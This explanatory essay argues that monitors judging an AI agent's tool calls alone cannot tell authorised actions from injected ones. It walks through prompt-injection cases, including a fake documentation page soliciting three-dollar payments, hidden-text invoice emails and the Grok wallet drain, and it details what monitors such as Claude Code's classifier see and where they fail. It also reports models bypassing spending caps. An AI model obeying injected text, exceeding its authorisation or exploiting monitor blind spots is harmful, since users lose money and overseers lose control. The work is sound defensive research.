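# Why monitors that judge single actions miss harm that depends on where an instruction came from

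## When does harm depend on where an instruction came from?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a software tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. People now let agents read their mail, edit their files, run code and pay their bills. Agents make mistakes, and strangers can trick them, so companies that deploy agents often add a monitor, which is a program, a second model or a person that decides whether to allow an action or flag it.

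The simplest monitors judge each action by itself. This is enough when an action is bad no matter who asked for it. But whether many other actions are harmful depends on where the instruction came from. For example, a payment is proper if the agent's user asked for it and theft if the instruction came from a stranger's email, yet the action looks the same in both cases.

### The agent loop

A task begins when a user types a request, the prompt. The model reads the prompt together with the developer's standing instructions and any notes saved from earlier sessions. It then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus the arguments for it. Ordinary software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads at the next step. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write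 one step as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here the model f draws the action a at step t, given the prompt p, the record Tr of all earlier actions and results, and the memory M. In the example, a user asks a cooking assistant for a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients for it. The assistant searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, compares the ingredient list with the pantry and orders what is missing. A run is the full sequence of actions and results in one task, often called a trajectory or trace.

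The model receives the user's order, the developer's rules, a recipe from a blog and a stranger's email all as text. Developers try to keep these sources apart by putting markers around outside text and training the model to rank some sources above others. Siu and colleagues judge that both methods remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them, because a marker around a piece of text does not determine whether the model obeys it.

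A principal is a person or system entitled to instruct the agent, which includes its user and usually the company that set it up. Authority is a source's right to decide a given action or one of that action's arguments. This right has limits. For example, a user may order payments from her own account but not from her neighbour's. Influence is the measurable effect of a piece of text on what the agent does, whether or not the text's source has any authority. Provenance is where a piece of text or data came from and the path it took to the action.

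Take a landlord whose agent can open her mailbox and her bank account. One morning she tells it to pay Norvell Roofing 4,200 euros for a repair, to the account ending in 7731. The agent makes this call:

`send_payment(payee="Norvell Roofing", account="...7731", amount=4200)`

In a different run, the landlord asks only for a summary of the morning's mail. One message is from Norvell Roofing, which has never worked on her roof, and it tells any assistant reading it to pay the enclosed bill. The agent complies, even though the email has no authority to instruct it, and makes a call identical, character for character, to the one in the previous run.

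These two runs form a matched pair, meaning that they contain the same action and differ only in whether someone entitled to authorise it had done so. An action-only monitor receives the proposed call but not the events that led to it, so its input is the same in both runs and it has no basis for different verdicts.

The landlord's second run is an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the agent, who tries to persuade it to break its developer's rules. Usage varies, so it helps to check the definitions in vendors' material. For example, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for text that tries to make an email agent act, and "indirect" for text that tries to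 fool a mail filter into passing a bad message.

### Three kinds of harm

Some harm is visible in the action itself. A typical example is a command that erases a disk. A monitor can stop that command without knowing who asked for it, because few tasks need it and those that do can wait while a human confirms. Even this judgement depends on how rarely the command is innocent, since an administrator retiring an old machine has good reason to wipe it. Siu and colleagues use the milder example of deleting one numbered file, which is tidying up in one run and destruction of data in another. Payments, by contrast, are nearly all innocent, and a monitor that stopped every one would prevent the landlord's agent from paying her roofer.

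Other harm arises only from a sequence of steps that are each harmless alone. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a code repository and later runs a command that opens the whole repository to every account on the machine. Copying a file and loosening permissions on a shared folder are both routine, but together they expose the file. To catch this, a monitor has to take the first step into account when it judges the second, and work out what state the two leave behind. It does not need information about who asked for either step. Siu and colleagues concede that the checks in their own framework miss such cases, because those checks test whether each action serves the task and do not track how changes to the system add up.

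The harm in the landlord's case depends on where the instruction came from, which a list of past actions does not show. Suppose that in the honest run the agent had also opened the mailbox to look up the invoice number. Both runs would then have the same calls in the same order, first reading mail and then paying 4,200 euros. They would differ in which text the agent was following when it paid and who had written that text.

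The same attack can produce any of these harms. If an attacker injects an email telling the agent to wipe a disk, a monitor that looks only at the action is enough to catch it. But an attacker who knows about such a monitor will ask for something the agent does every day.

### The confused deputy

This problem arose in computer security well before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

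Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, and kept it in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to its own file in SYSX. To make that possible, the staff gave it a special licence to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

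Hardy then has trouble finding the faulty part. The code that wrote the debugging output did what it should, since customers had good reasons to name files in other directories. The programmers could not have added a check for the directory name SYSX, because the name did not exist when they wrote the code, and such a check would have blocked people with a legitimate claim to write there. A check for the billing file alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed. He concludes that the code was correct until the staff granted the licence, which made it wrong. The rules for opening files had fourteen "ands" and "ors" when Hardy last wrote them out, and each new clause had made some secure program insecure or broken some legitimate one.

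Hardy explains that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of the customer who had started it, and had "no way to keep them apart". It was supposed to use its licence to write statistics and the customer's rights to write debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which to apply. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer who wants output in a certain file hands over the capability for that file, and a customer who has no right to write to the billing records doesn't have a capability for them.

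An agent with a mailbox and a bank login is in a similar position to the compiler. The landlord has authorized it to move her money. The sender of the fraudulent bill has no such authority, but he can send text that the agent will read. If the agent acts on that text, the bank receives a request with the landlord's credentials, and every check at the bank passes, as the operating system's check did at Tymshare.

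The agent is worse off than Hardy's compiler in one respect. The compiler had separate lines of code for the statistics and for the debugging output, so its programmers knew at each point whose authority they meant to use and lacked only a way to express it. A language model has no such separate lines of code. It receives the order and the email in one body of text, with no record of which one is meant to authorize a given payment.

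Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where a legitimate user asks the agent for something beyond the user's own rights. In their example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can open the personnel database, though the employee cannot. Hardy's customer fits this description because he was allowed to run the compiler but not to overwrite the billing file. Someone who writes a malicious email, by contrast, has no right to use the agent at all.

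### What a defence has to find out

To tell the landlord's two runs apart, someone has to say what else counts besides the call. Siu and colleagues offer a list, drawn from 87 papers on attacks and defences. They ran no experiments, and their framework is a set of definitions to be judged by how well it sorts cases. They call the list the execution context:

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

The first three items are the prompt, the record of the run and the memory, as before. E is the state of the outside world that the agent acts on, such as the contents of a shopping cart. S is the set of sources authenticated at that moment, which includes logged-in users and trusted system processes but excludes web pages, outside files and incoming mail. G is a graph of permissions that records which sources may reach which others. On this account, security depends on both the action and its context, so of two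 identical actions, one can be secure and the other not. The authors argue that a defence that inspects only the action cannot separate cases that differ only in S, in the user's objective or in the permissions.

An action is secure in its context if four properties hold together. Task alignment requires that the user's objective is one the agent may pursue, and that the run as a whole still pursues it. The cooking assistant breaks this when a recipe recommends a brand of pan and it starts shopping for a skillet, expanding the task without anyone telling it to. Action alignment requires each step to serve the user's objective. An assistant asked for recipe suggestions breaks this if it queries the user's medical records, even if it has access to them and is still working on the recipes. Source authorisation requires that the instructions the agent followed came from authenticated sources.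 Data isolation requires that information moves only where the permission graph allows, so that one user's grocery budget does not appear in a reply to another.

The landlord's second run fails on two of the four. It fails source authorisation because the instruction to pay came from outside, and action alignment because a payment doesn't help fulfil a request to summarise mail.

The framework uses two functions to establish the first of those failures. The instruction attribution function takes the action, the model and everything the model had read, and returns the inputs that worked as instructions for that action. The source attribution function takes an input and returns its sources. For the landlord's honest run, the first function would return her own message and the second would return her name. For the other run, they would return the email and an outside sender. Three more functions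 determine the prompt's objective, whether the run serves it, and whether the action serves it.

Siu and colleagues call all five functions oracles, in the sense used in cryptography: each specifies what information would be sufficient, whether or not anyone knows how to compute it. Real defences approximate them, often badly. Siu and colleagues describe finding which input the model followed as an open problem in the study of model internals, where present methods give only coarse answers. Finding where an input came from requires tracking information through a neural network after the model has read, mixed and rewritten it. The definition of an instruction is also a problem. An input counts as an instruction if it caused the action, but Siu and colleagues acknowledge that causation comes in degrees, while their function returns only yes or no.

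An indirect injection requires an instruction in outside data, but not every such instruction is an injection. Siu and colleagues reject treating them all as attacks, even though this would avoid the need for the first function, which is hard to build. In their example, a user tells the agent to follow a recipe from a website that includes the step "bake at 350°F". This instruction comes from an unauthenticated source, but the agent should follow it, and a defence that blocks it stops the user's own task. On their definition, an injection occurs when the agent follows an input from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

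Siu and colleagues cite results that bear on the drawbacks of the cruder rule. The results come from AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents do office-style tasks with attacks planted in their data. A detector that screened for injected prompts cut the success rate of targeted attacks by 86 percent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed with no attack present from 69.0 to 41.5 percent.

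The paper says an older definition, by Liu and colleagues, wrongly covers the baking instruction. But the paper's formal version of that definition also requires that the action fail to serve the task. Baking does serve the task, so the older definition doesn't cover it either. The two definitions then differ only in whether an authenticated source can count as an outside source.

The paper's other weakness, which matters more for payments, is that its formal condition for security excuses an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. In one of the paper's examples, the user has told the cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page tells it to use a particular stored payment card. The paper calls this a violation because only the user may choose the card, but the formal condition would allow the order because the purchase serves the task.

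The example seems right, but the formula seems too loose. It could be repaired by asking about authority for each argument of the action separately. The user had decided that there should be an order, but she had not left the choice of card to a website. The landlord could have faced the same problem if she had told her agent to pay whatever bills had come in. A payment to Norvell Roofing would then appear to serve her request, and whether it was harmful would depend on who was entitled to say that the bill was owed.

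### Attacks that ended in an ordinary payment or message

In 2026, attackers used a website to try to get AI agents to make payments too small for a monitor to flag. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a first-hand report by the security company's research team, describes the site, which posed as documentation for a Python library. Its makers filled it with keywords so that it would rank high when an agent or a person searched for help with that library. The page told readers that they could fix a certain error by buying a developer's licence key for three dollars. The makers repeated this in text placed off the visible screen, where a program would read it but a human would not see it, and in the structured data that search engines use to classify a page. An agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether to a fixed wallet address, and the site then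 displayed a fake key.

Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying and gave it no spending limit. It then ran the agent against the site with 26 models, in a sandbox that held no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear whether anyone lost money to the page. The wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, which Zscaler thinks may come from earlier frauds.

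Developers do buy three-dollar licence keys. If the library had been real and had needed a key, an agent with permission to spend could rightly have made an identical payment. Besides the instruction to pay, the page contained a false reason why the payment was part of the job, so a judge who asked whether the action served the user's task, and who believed the page, would have approved it.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspects attackers choose amounts of one to five dollars to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits users set for their agents. Such a limit is an action-only rule. It caps the loss from any one payment but does not distinguish a purchase the user wants from one she doesn't. The limits may also fail. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that when researchers at Cornell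 Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, nine bypassed user-set policies in at least some conditions to lift spending caps.

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on 22 October, which also closely resembles the landlord's forged bill. The senders emailed invoices for around 88,000 dollars to financial controllers, with a fabricated reply chain and a discount about to expire. Unlike older invoice fraud, the emails also contained an instruction to email agents, written in characters that a human reader cannot see.

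Sometimes the harmful action is only a message. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, report a test of a digital bank's assistant. They sent two cents to a customer's account and wrote their instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a phishing message inside the bank's own app. The assistant is meant to answer customers, so there was no unusual tool call to notice.

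In May 2026, a theft of this kind cost real money, though the details are second-hand. The stolen tokens were in a wallet belonging to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A payment service called Bankr had set up the wallet automatically, and Bankr's bot carries out commands it finds in public posts. According to the reconstruction in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, a stranger posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply that also tagged the payment bot. The bot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens. The stranger's post has since disappeared, and CryptoSlate's reporters could not examine it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the loss at about 150,000 dollars, of which about 80 percent was returned. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked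 Crypto Wallet* (2026), an incident entry with a machine-written summary, gives a range of 150,000 to 200,000 dollars.

Bankr's founder told reporters that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that it was controlled entirely through Grok's account. The order to send the tokens came from that account, so a check on the immediate sender would have passed, even though the instruction originated with a person one step earlier in the chain.

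## Why is the action alone not enough to judge by?

The landlord's two runs look the same to an action-only monitor. A short proof shows that this limits the accuracy of any such monitor, from a list of banned words to the most capable language model.

### The argument from matched pairs

Let q be the probability that a monitor flags the call that pays Norvell Roofing 4,200 euros. A monitor made of fixed rules gives the same result every time, so its q is either 0 or 1. A language model may give different results for the same call, so its q can be anywhere in between. Either way, q depends only on what the monitor receives, which is the same call in both runs, so it flags the fraudulent payment and the honest one with the same probability.

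Across many matched pairs involving different payments, messages and deletions, the monitor may be more likely to flag some actions than others, so q varies from pair to pair. Its expected detection rate, the share of unauthorised actions it flags, is the average of q over all the pairs. Its expected false-alarm rate, the share of authorised actions it flags, is the same average, so the two rates are equal.

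The argument holds however the monitor arrives at q. Using a stronger model, letting it reason for longer or taking a vote among ten models may change q, but q will still be the same for both members of a pair. To catch every attack in a set of matched pairs, the monitor therefore has to stop every honest action in the set as well. A monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same action never judges both members of a pair correctly. If its verdicts are random and independent, it judges both correctly with probability q(1 − q), which is at most one quarter.

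*Faramesh* (2026) describes a gate between agents and their tools that is designed to put each proposed action into a standard form and give identical actions the same verdict whenever the state and policy are also the same. This makes the gate predictable and easier to audit. But it will get one case in a matched pair wrong unless the state includes information about where the instruction came from.

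### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 payments in a month, strangers' emails caused 20 of them, and those 20 look like the rest. An action-only monitor that flags 5 percent of payments will, on average, catch one attack and raise 499 false alarms. Attacks make up 0.2 percent of the flagged payments and 0.2 percent of all payments, so a flagged payment is no more likely to be an attack than one picked at random. If a stricter monitor flags half of all payments, it will catch 10 attacks on average and raise 4,990 false alarms, and attacks will still make up 0.2 percent of the flagged payments.

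Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Let π be the share of actions that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

P(attack | flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When d equals f, they cancel, and what remains is π.

When attacks are rare, even a monitor that is good at telling them from ordinary activity can raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per thousand records, only about 2 percent of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to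 them. He cites old security lore that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during the working day, when false alarms have made the guards lax.

Prompt injection detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested classifiers that screen text before a language model reads it. Unlike action monitors, these classifiers can use the wording of the attack as evidence. When one input in ten was an attack, 89.3 percent of the best-scoring classifier's alarms were correct. If one input in a thousand were an attack, which Shire and Kim consider realistic, only 7.0 percent would be correct. This is why *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) puts most weight on how many attacks a detector catches when it flags only 1 percent of harmless tool outputs.

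Still, that classifier performs far better than the action-only monitor. On Shire and Kim's main test set, it wrongly flagged about 1.3 percent of harmless inputs and caught nearly all attacks. A payment monitor with the same error rates would catch almost all of the 20 injected payments and raise about 130 false alarms, which one person could check in a day or two. The action-only monitor raises 499 false alarms for each attack it catches, and adjusting its threshold doesn't improve that ratio.

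### A bound for any monitor

Matched pairs are an extreme case, since the monitor receives the same input for the authorised and the unauthorised action. Usually, authorised and unauthorised actions overlap without being identical. For example, an attacker's payments might be somewhat larger on average than the user's.

Let z stand for everything the monitor receives about a case. Write P₀ for the distribution of z over authorised cases and P₁ for its distribution over unauthorised ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs:

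TV(P₁, P₀) = max over A of | P₁(A) − P₀(A) |

The total variation distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no input can occur under both. When the possible inputs can be listed, it equals half the sum of |P₁(z) − P₀(z)| over all inputs z.

For any monitor that decides from z alone,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

To prove this, let A be the set of inputs that the monitor flags. The monitor's detection rate is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(A), so the difference between them cannot exceed the largest gap between P₁ and P₀ over all sets. The bound also covers monitors that decide partly at random. If such a monitor flags input z with probability q(z), the difference is the sum of q(z)(P₁(z) − P₀(z)) over all inputs. That sum is largest when q(z) is 1 wherever P₁(z) exceeds P₀(z) and 0 everywhere else, and a monitor with those probabilities doesn't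 use chance.

A monitor can reach the bound by flagging exactly those inputs that are more common among attacks than among authorised actions. The distance is therefore the best score any monitor can achieve with this evidence. A better monitor can get closer to that limit but cannot raise it. Adding an input raises the limit if it helps to separate authorised cases from unauthorised ones, and never lowers it, because a monitor can ignore the new input.

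Suppose the monitor of the 10,000 payments also records whether the agent opened outside mail before it paid. Suppose the agent had done so before all 20 injected payments and 30 percent of the honest ones. The distance rises from 0 to 0.7. Flagging every payment that followed outside mail would catch all 20 attacks but also raise 2,994 false alarms, so about one flag in 150 would be right. The monitor now has usable evidence, but few companies would want to employ enough people to review that many flags.

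Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state this bound for a different kind of monitor. They had AI agents write programs to play video games and run simulated services, along with runtime checks to warn when a program had stopped working. Then they changed the environment so that the programs failed. In the game Seaquest, the checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52 percent of the failures. Without changing the programs, they added checks on other statistics from the execution records. The miss rate fell to 3.7 percent when the added statistics concerned variables related to the failure, but stayed at about 50 percent when they were unrelated.

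These experiments had no attacker, so they show only that the evidence was the limiting factor in one setting. A capable model can still help when it chooses what to examine. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back to fix a failure, the checks it wrote for new Seaquest programs missed 6 percent of failures instead of 69 percent. The bound doesn't rule this out, because Codex decided which parts of the record the checks would examine. An action-only monitor can't make that choice, because someone else has already reduced its input to the tool call.

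### A benchmark of matched pairs

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests the argument on working defences. Its benchmark consists of matched pairs of runs that end in the same irreversible action, such as deploying code, sending a payment or changing a database. In one run, a verified chain of steps connects the action to an authenticated user who asked for it, while the other run has no such justification. The paper evaluates five defences on five families of pairs and measures separation, which is how often a defence told the two runs apart.

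Keyword filters separated none of the pairs. A language model used as a judge separated the two families in which the user's intent was visible and scored 0 percent on the other three. One of those three tested chain verifiability, which is whether the records support every link between the user's order and the action. There the judge mostly erred by allowing actions it should have stopped. The researchers repeated this part of the test, in a single run, with three stronger judges, which also failed. They conclude that the judges failed because of the information they received, not because of how capable they were.

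The judge partly succeeded, but it could not have separated the two runs in any family if it had received only the tool call, however visible the intent. The abstract of *Same Action, Different Justification* exists in two versions, which describe the judge differently. One calls it an "input-action" judge, which suggests that it received the user's request as well as the action. The other refers to "endpoint-only" judges and lists the fields visible at the endpoint as the tool name, target and parameters. The first description fits the results better, because the judge used the request as evidence when the request differed between the two runs.

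The versions also differ about how general the failure was. In the first, the base benchmark's judge fails completely on three families, but the stronger judges repeat only the failure on chain verifiability. In the second, three judges score near zero on both chain verifiability and delegated scope (whether an agent stayed within the permission that someone passed on to it). Results varied by model on another family, where the user's intent was ambiguous. This is consistent with the bound, because an ambiguous request contains some evidence that a better judge may be able to use, whereas a gap in the chain of authorisation leaves no evidence in the request or the action.

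Besides testing judges with matched cases, researchers have used them to audit defences that score how strongly outside text influenced an action (*Influence Is Not Authority*, 2026).

### Causal-Chain Authorization and its assumptions

Causal-Chain Authorization (CCA), a gate proposed alongside the benchmark, verifies that an unbroken chain connects the action to an authenticated order, compares the action with that order, and enforces the limits of any permission that one party passed to another. In the landlord's honest run, the chain would lead back to her message. In the fraudulent run, it would lead back to an email from outside, and the gate would stop the payment. CCA separated all five families, with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds.

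Unlike the judges, CCA receives trusted metadata about where the instruction originated, what scope each party delegated and how much of the path the audit record covers. The two sides of a pair differ largely in these facts, so a gate that reads them correctly should score close to 100 percent. The result shows that the metadata is enough to separate the pairs, but not that a company could obtain such metadata from a real agent. The second version of the abstract therefore limits the finding to "the explicit assumptions of this harness", meaning the test software that supplied the metadata.

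The metadata can come from signatures. Each program that handles a request signs its own contribution, and together the signatures prove authorisation and record provenance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that participants cannot later deny the steps they signed. However, every participant has to sign, and a company that connects its agent to other firms' tools cannot always make those firms do so. The signatures also cover only the handoff from one program to another, so they do not show which sentence the language model followed.

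CCA states two further limits. A sound path does not guarantee sound content. Suppose the landlord tells her agent to pay the roofer's latest invoice, and a fraudster has altered the account number on it. Every link in the chain from her instruction to the invoice to the payment is in order, but the money still goes to the fraudster. CCA also does not reason about conditional evidence. If the landlord's order was to pay once the surveyor has confirmed that the roof is watertight, someone has to decide whether the surveyor's letter confirms this, because the chain alone doesn't show it.

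A genuine approval can also become outdated. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published advisories about three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do, and in the other 5 it remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. The service that carries out such an action can still report success. In tests with five models, all five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects when nothing alerted them to the change, even where they could have discovered it by checking. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking, just as the action is executed, that the approval is still in force, that the facts behind it still hold and that it covers exactly this effect.

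Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, reached a similar conclusion about what a reviewer needs, using teams of agents that handled protected data. Each test paired a use of data that policy prohibited with one that the task required, and a defence succeeded only if it blocked the first and let the second go through. They write the score as

C = (1 − D)A

where D is 1 if the prohibited use took place and A is 1 if the required use did. A defence that blocks everything scores 0, as does one that allows everything.

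In some tests, the two items had the same class and shape, as two access codes might, but opposite permissions. A reviewer that looked only at the class of the data withheld most of the prohibited values but failed to let the required ones through, so it never achieved joint success. Stronger detection of sensitive content did not solve this, since both values were sensitive. When Zhang and colleagues linked each value to its own entry in a trusted policy and had ordinary software enforce the resulting permissions, joint success rose from zero to about 99 percent. The attacker could write false claims of permission into documents but could not alter the policy. In a separate experiment, such claims had little effect on what the system did.

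### Attacks that look odd

Many real attacks look different from the user's normal business. A thief usually wants the money sent to his own account, which the landlord has probably never paid before. Banks have long flagged payments to unfamiliar payees without asking who suggested them, and a monitor for an agent can do the same.

This monitor needs an additional input, a list of the accounts the landlord has already paid, because an account number is not strange by itself. The list is easy to keep and contains nothing about provenance. Suppose that 15 of the 20 injected payments go to new payees, while only 3 percent of the ordinary payments do. By flagging new payees, the monitor catches 15 attacks and raises about 299 false alarms. Nearly 5 percent of its flags are right, which is more than twenty times better than picking payments at random. The argument about matched pairs is not a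 good reason for a company to give up this check.

The check does not help detect the other five attacks, which are now among some 9,700 payments to familiar accounts. If they resemble those payments in every other respect, the monitor can again only guess which payments are attacks. If a share s of all attacks has exactly the same distribution as authorised actions, that share adds nothing to the distance in the bound, so the distance is at most 1 − s. The matched-pair argument applies to that share but does not establish how large it is.

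Attackers have some control over s. The fake library page that Zscaler found asked for only three dollars. Spending limits and lists of known payees push attackers towards such requests, though an attacker who takes only three dollars at a time does less damage. These checks also flag some honest users' payments. If the landlord has just hired Norvell Roofing for the first time, the monitor flags her payment because the firm is a new payee.

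If a thief needs the money sent to a new account, that account will often expose him. But a roofer who has worked for a landlord before can email her agent a second bill for the same job, and the money will go to an account she has paid many times. Other attacks, such as getting the agent to delete a file, don't involve an account.

Data theft can also happen through an ordinary tool call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies cases in which an agent makes a correctly formed call to a tool but includes information it had no permission to disclose there. The monitor can't detect the problem from the form of the call or the choice of tool. The paper proposes a defence that labels each protected item with its source and allowed uses. The defence takes these labels, the task's purpose and the permitted destination from trusted records, and ignores any claim of authority in the call or in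 documents the agent has retrieved. It can recognise protected items in a call's arguments, but it misses arbitrary paraphrases.

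## Does it help to show the monitor the user's request or the whole transcript?

The landlord's two runs end in the same call but begin with different requests, so a monitor that also reads the request can give them different verdicts. The request is easy to supply because the software around the agent already stores it. That software also stores the transcript, the written record of the whole run, so a developer could supply that too.

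### Comparing the action with the request

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early version of the first check. They proposed that a monitor should ask whether an action serves the user's task, and not whether it looks harmful. Their system, Task Shield, uses a language model to extract every instruction from every message in the run. Instructions from the user go onto a list of tasks. Task Shield then takes each instruction from any other source, and each tool call the agent proposes, and scores how much it contributes to each task on the list, from 0 to 1. For a tool call e and user tasks t₁ to tₙ, the total is

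C(e) = c(e, t₁) + … + c(e, tₙ)

If the total is 0, Task Shield blocks the call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's tasks. The agent can then try again. If Task Shield finds that a tool result contains an instruction that serves none of the tasks, it passes the result on with a warning attached.

The graded scores allow for preparatory steps. Looking up which meeting rooms are free scores high as a step towards booking one. If the user asked the agent to share the project budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score, since the search may fail.

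If the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail, a payment to Norvell Roofing doesn't contribute to that task, so Task Shield should block it. In the honest run, the user asked for the payment, so Task Shield should allow it. The check can distinguish the two runs in any matched pair where only one of the user's requests calls for the action. It can also catch an argument that contradicts the request, such as when the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent addresses it to Bob.

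Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The strongest of three attacks succeeded in 47.69 percent of cases without a defence and in 2.07 percent with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent completed 69.79 percent of its users' tasks with Task Shield and 50.08 percent without it. Task Shield also slightly improved the agent's performance when there was no attack. In the banking tasks, 6.25 percent of attacks succeeded despite Task Shield, the highest rate among the benchmark's four kinds of work. Jia and colleagues ran each task once and used models from a single company. They warn that an attacker who adapts to Task Shield may be able to fool the language model inside it. That model reads the attacker's text because it has to check tool results for instructions.

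A harder problem is that users often leave the details of a task to a document. In another example from Jia and colleagues, the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the list contains paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. They accept that a tool result can define tasks in this way, and a check that blocked this would make the agent much less useful. But anyone who can add a line to the list can then order a payment that contributes to what the user asked for.

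### What Anthropic and Google show their monitors

Anthropic and Google both run monitors that compare actions with requests, and both deliberately withhold part of the run from the monitor. Anthropic's monitor is part of Claude Code, an agent for programmers. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, lets through most file reads and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the monitor.

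The monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls except read-only ones such as file searches, and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code also checks for such work and sends the monitor what it finds. Claude Code withholds tool results from the monitor. This applies to review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In a newer arrangement, Anthropic's servers do the review as part of the session's ordinary model requests, and the documentation does not state that tool results are withheld in that case.

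Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why its engineers withhold both tool results and the agent's own messages from the monitor. Tool results can bring hostile text into the run, and the agent's messages might contain a persuasive justification, for instance that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to a web address "for validation", and the agent does so. The monitor doesn't need to read the file, because sending secret keys to an outside address conflicts with what the user asked for, whatever prompted it.

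The engineers also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the monitor's input, but the monitor then did worse on a set of actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. They think a shorter record is easier to read and exposes the monitor to less of the agent's framing. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for. That version is close to an action-only monitor, and its result fits the argument from matched pairs.

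With the chosen inputs, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, and 17 percent of 52 real actions that had exceeded the user's wishes. Because the real cases were so few, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the monitor identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the agent overwrote the code's shared history. According to Anthropic's current configuration guide, only a message describing the exact action counts as explicit intent.

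Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers and slipped one dangerous command into each tester's permission prompts. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also tested auto mode's monitor with synthetic attacks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the monitor more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

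Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. But even with all permission checks off, only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models resisted almost every attack by themselves, so the monitor had very little to stop. None of these tests used matched pairs, so the error rates don't show how often the monitor can tell an authorised action from an identical unauthorised one.

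Google monitors the agent in its Chrome browser with a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each proposed action against the user's stated goal and can veto it. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the model that plans the agent's actions is open to injection because it reads web pages. The critic sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot poison it directly. Parker concedes that the critic has less context but considers its job simpler, since it only approves or rejects actions. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the same design eight months later. Neither source lists the metadata fields or gives an error rate. The agent also asks the user for approval before a purchase or payment.

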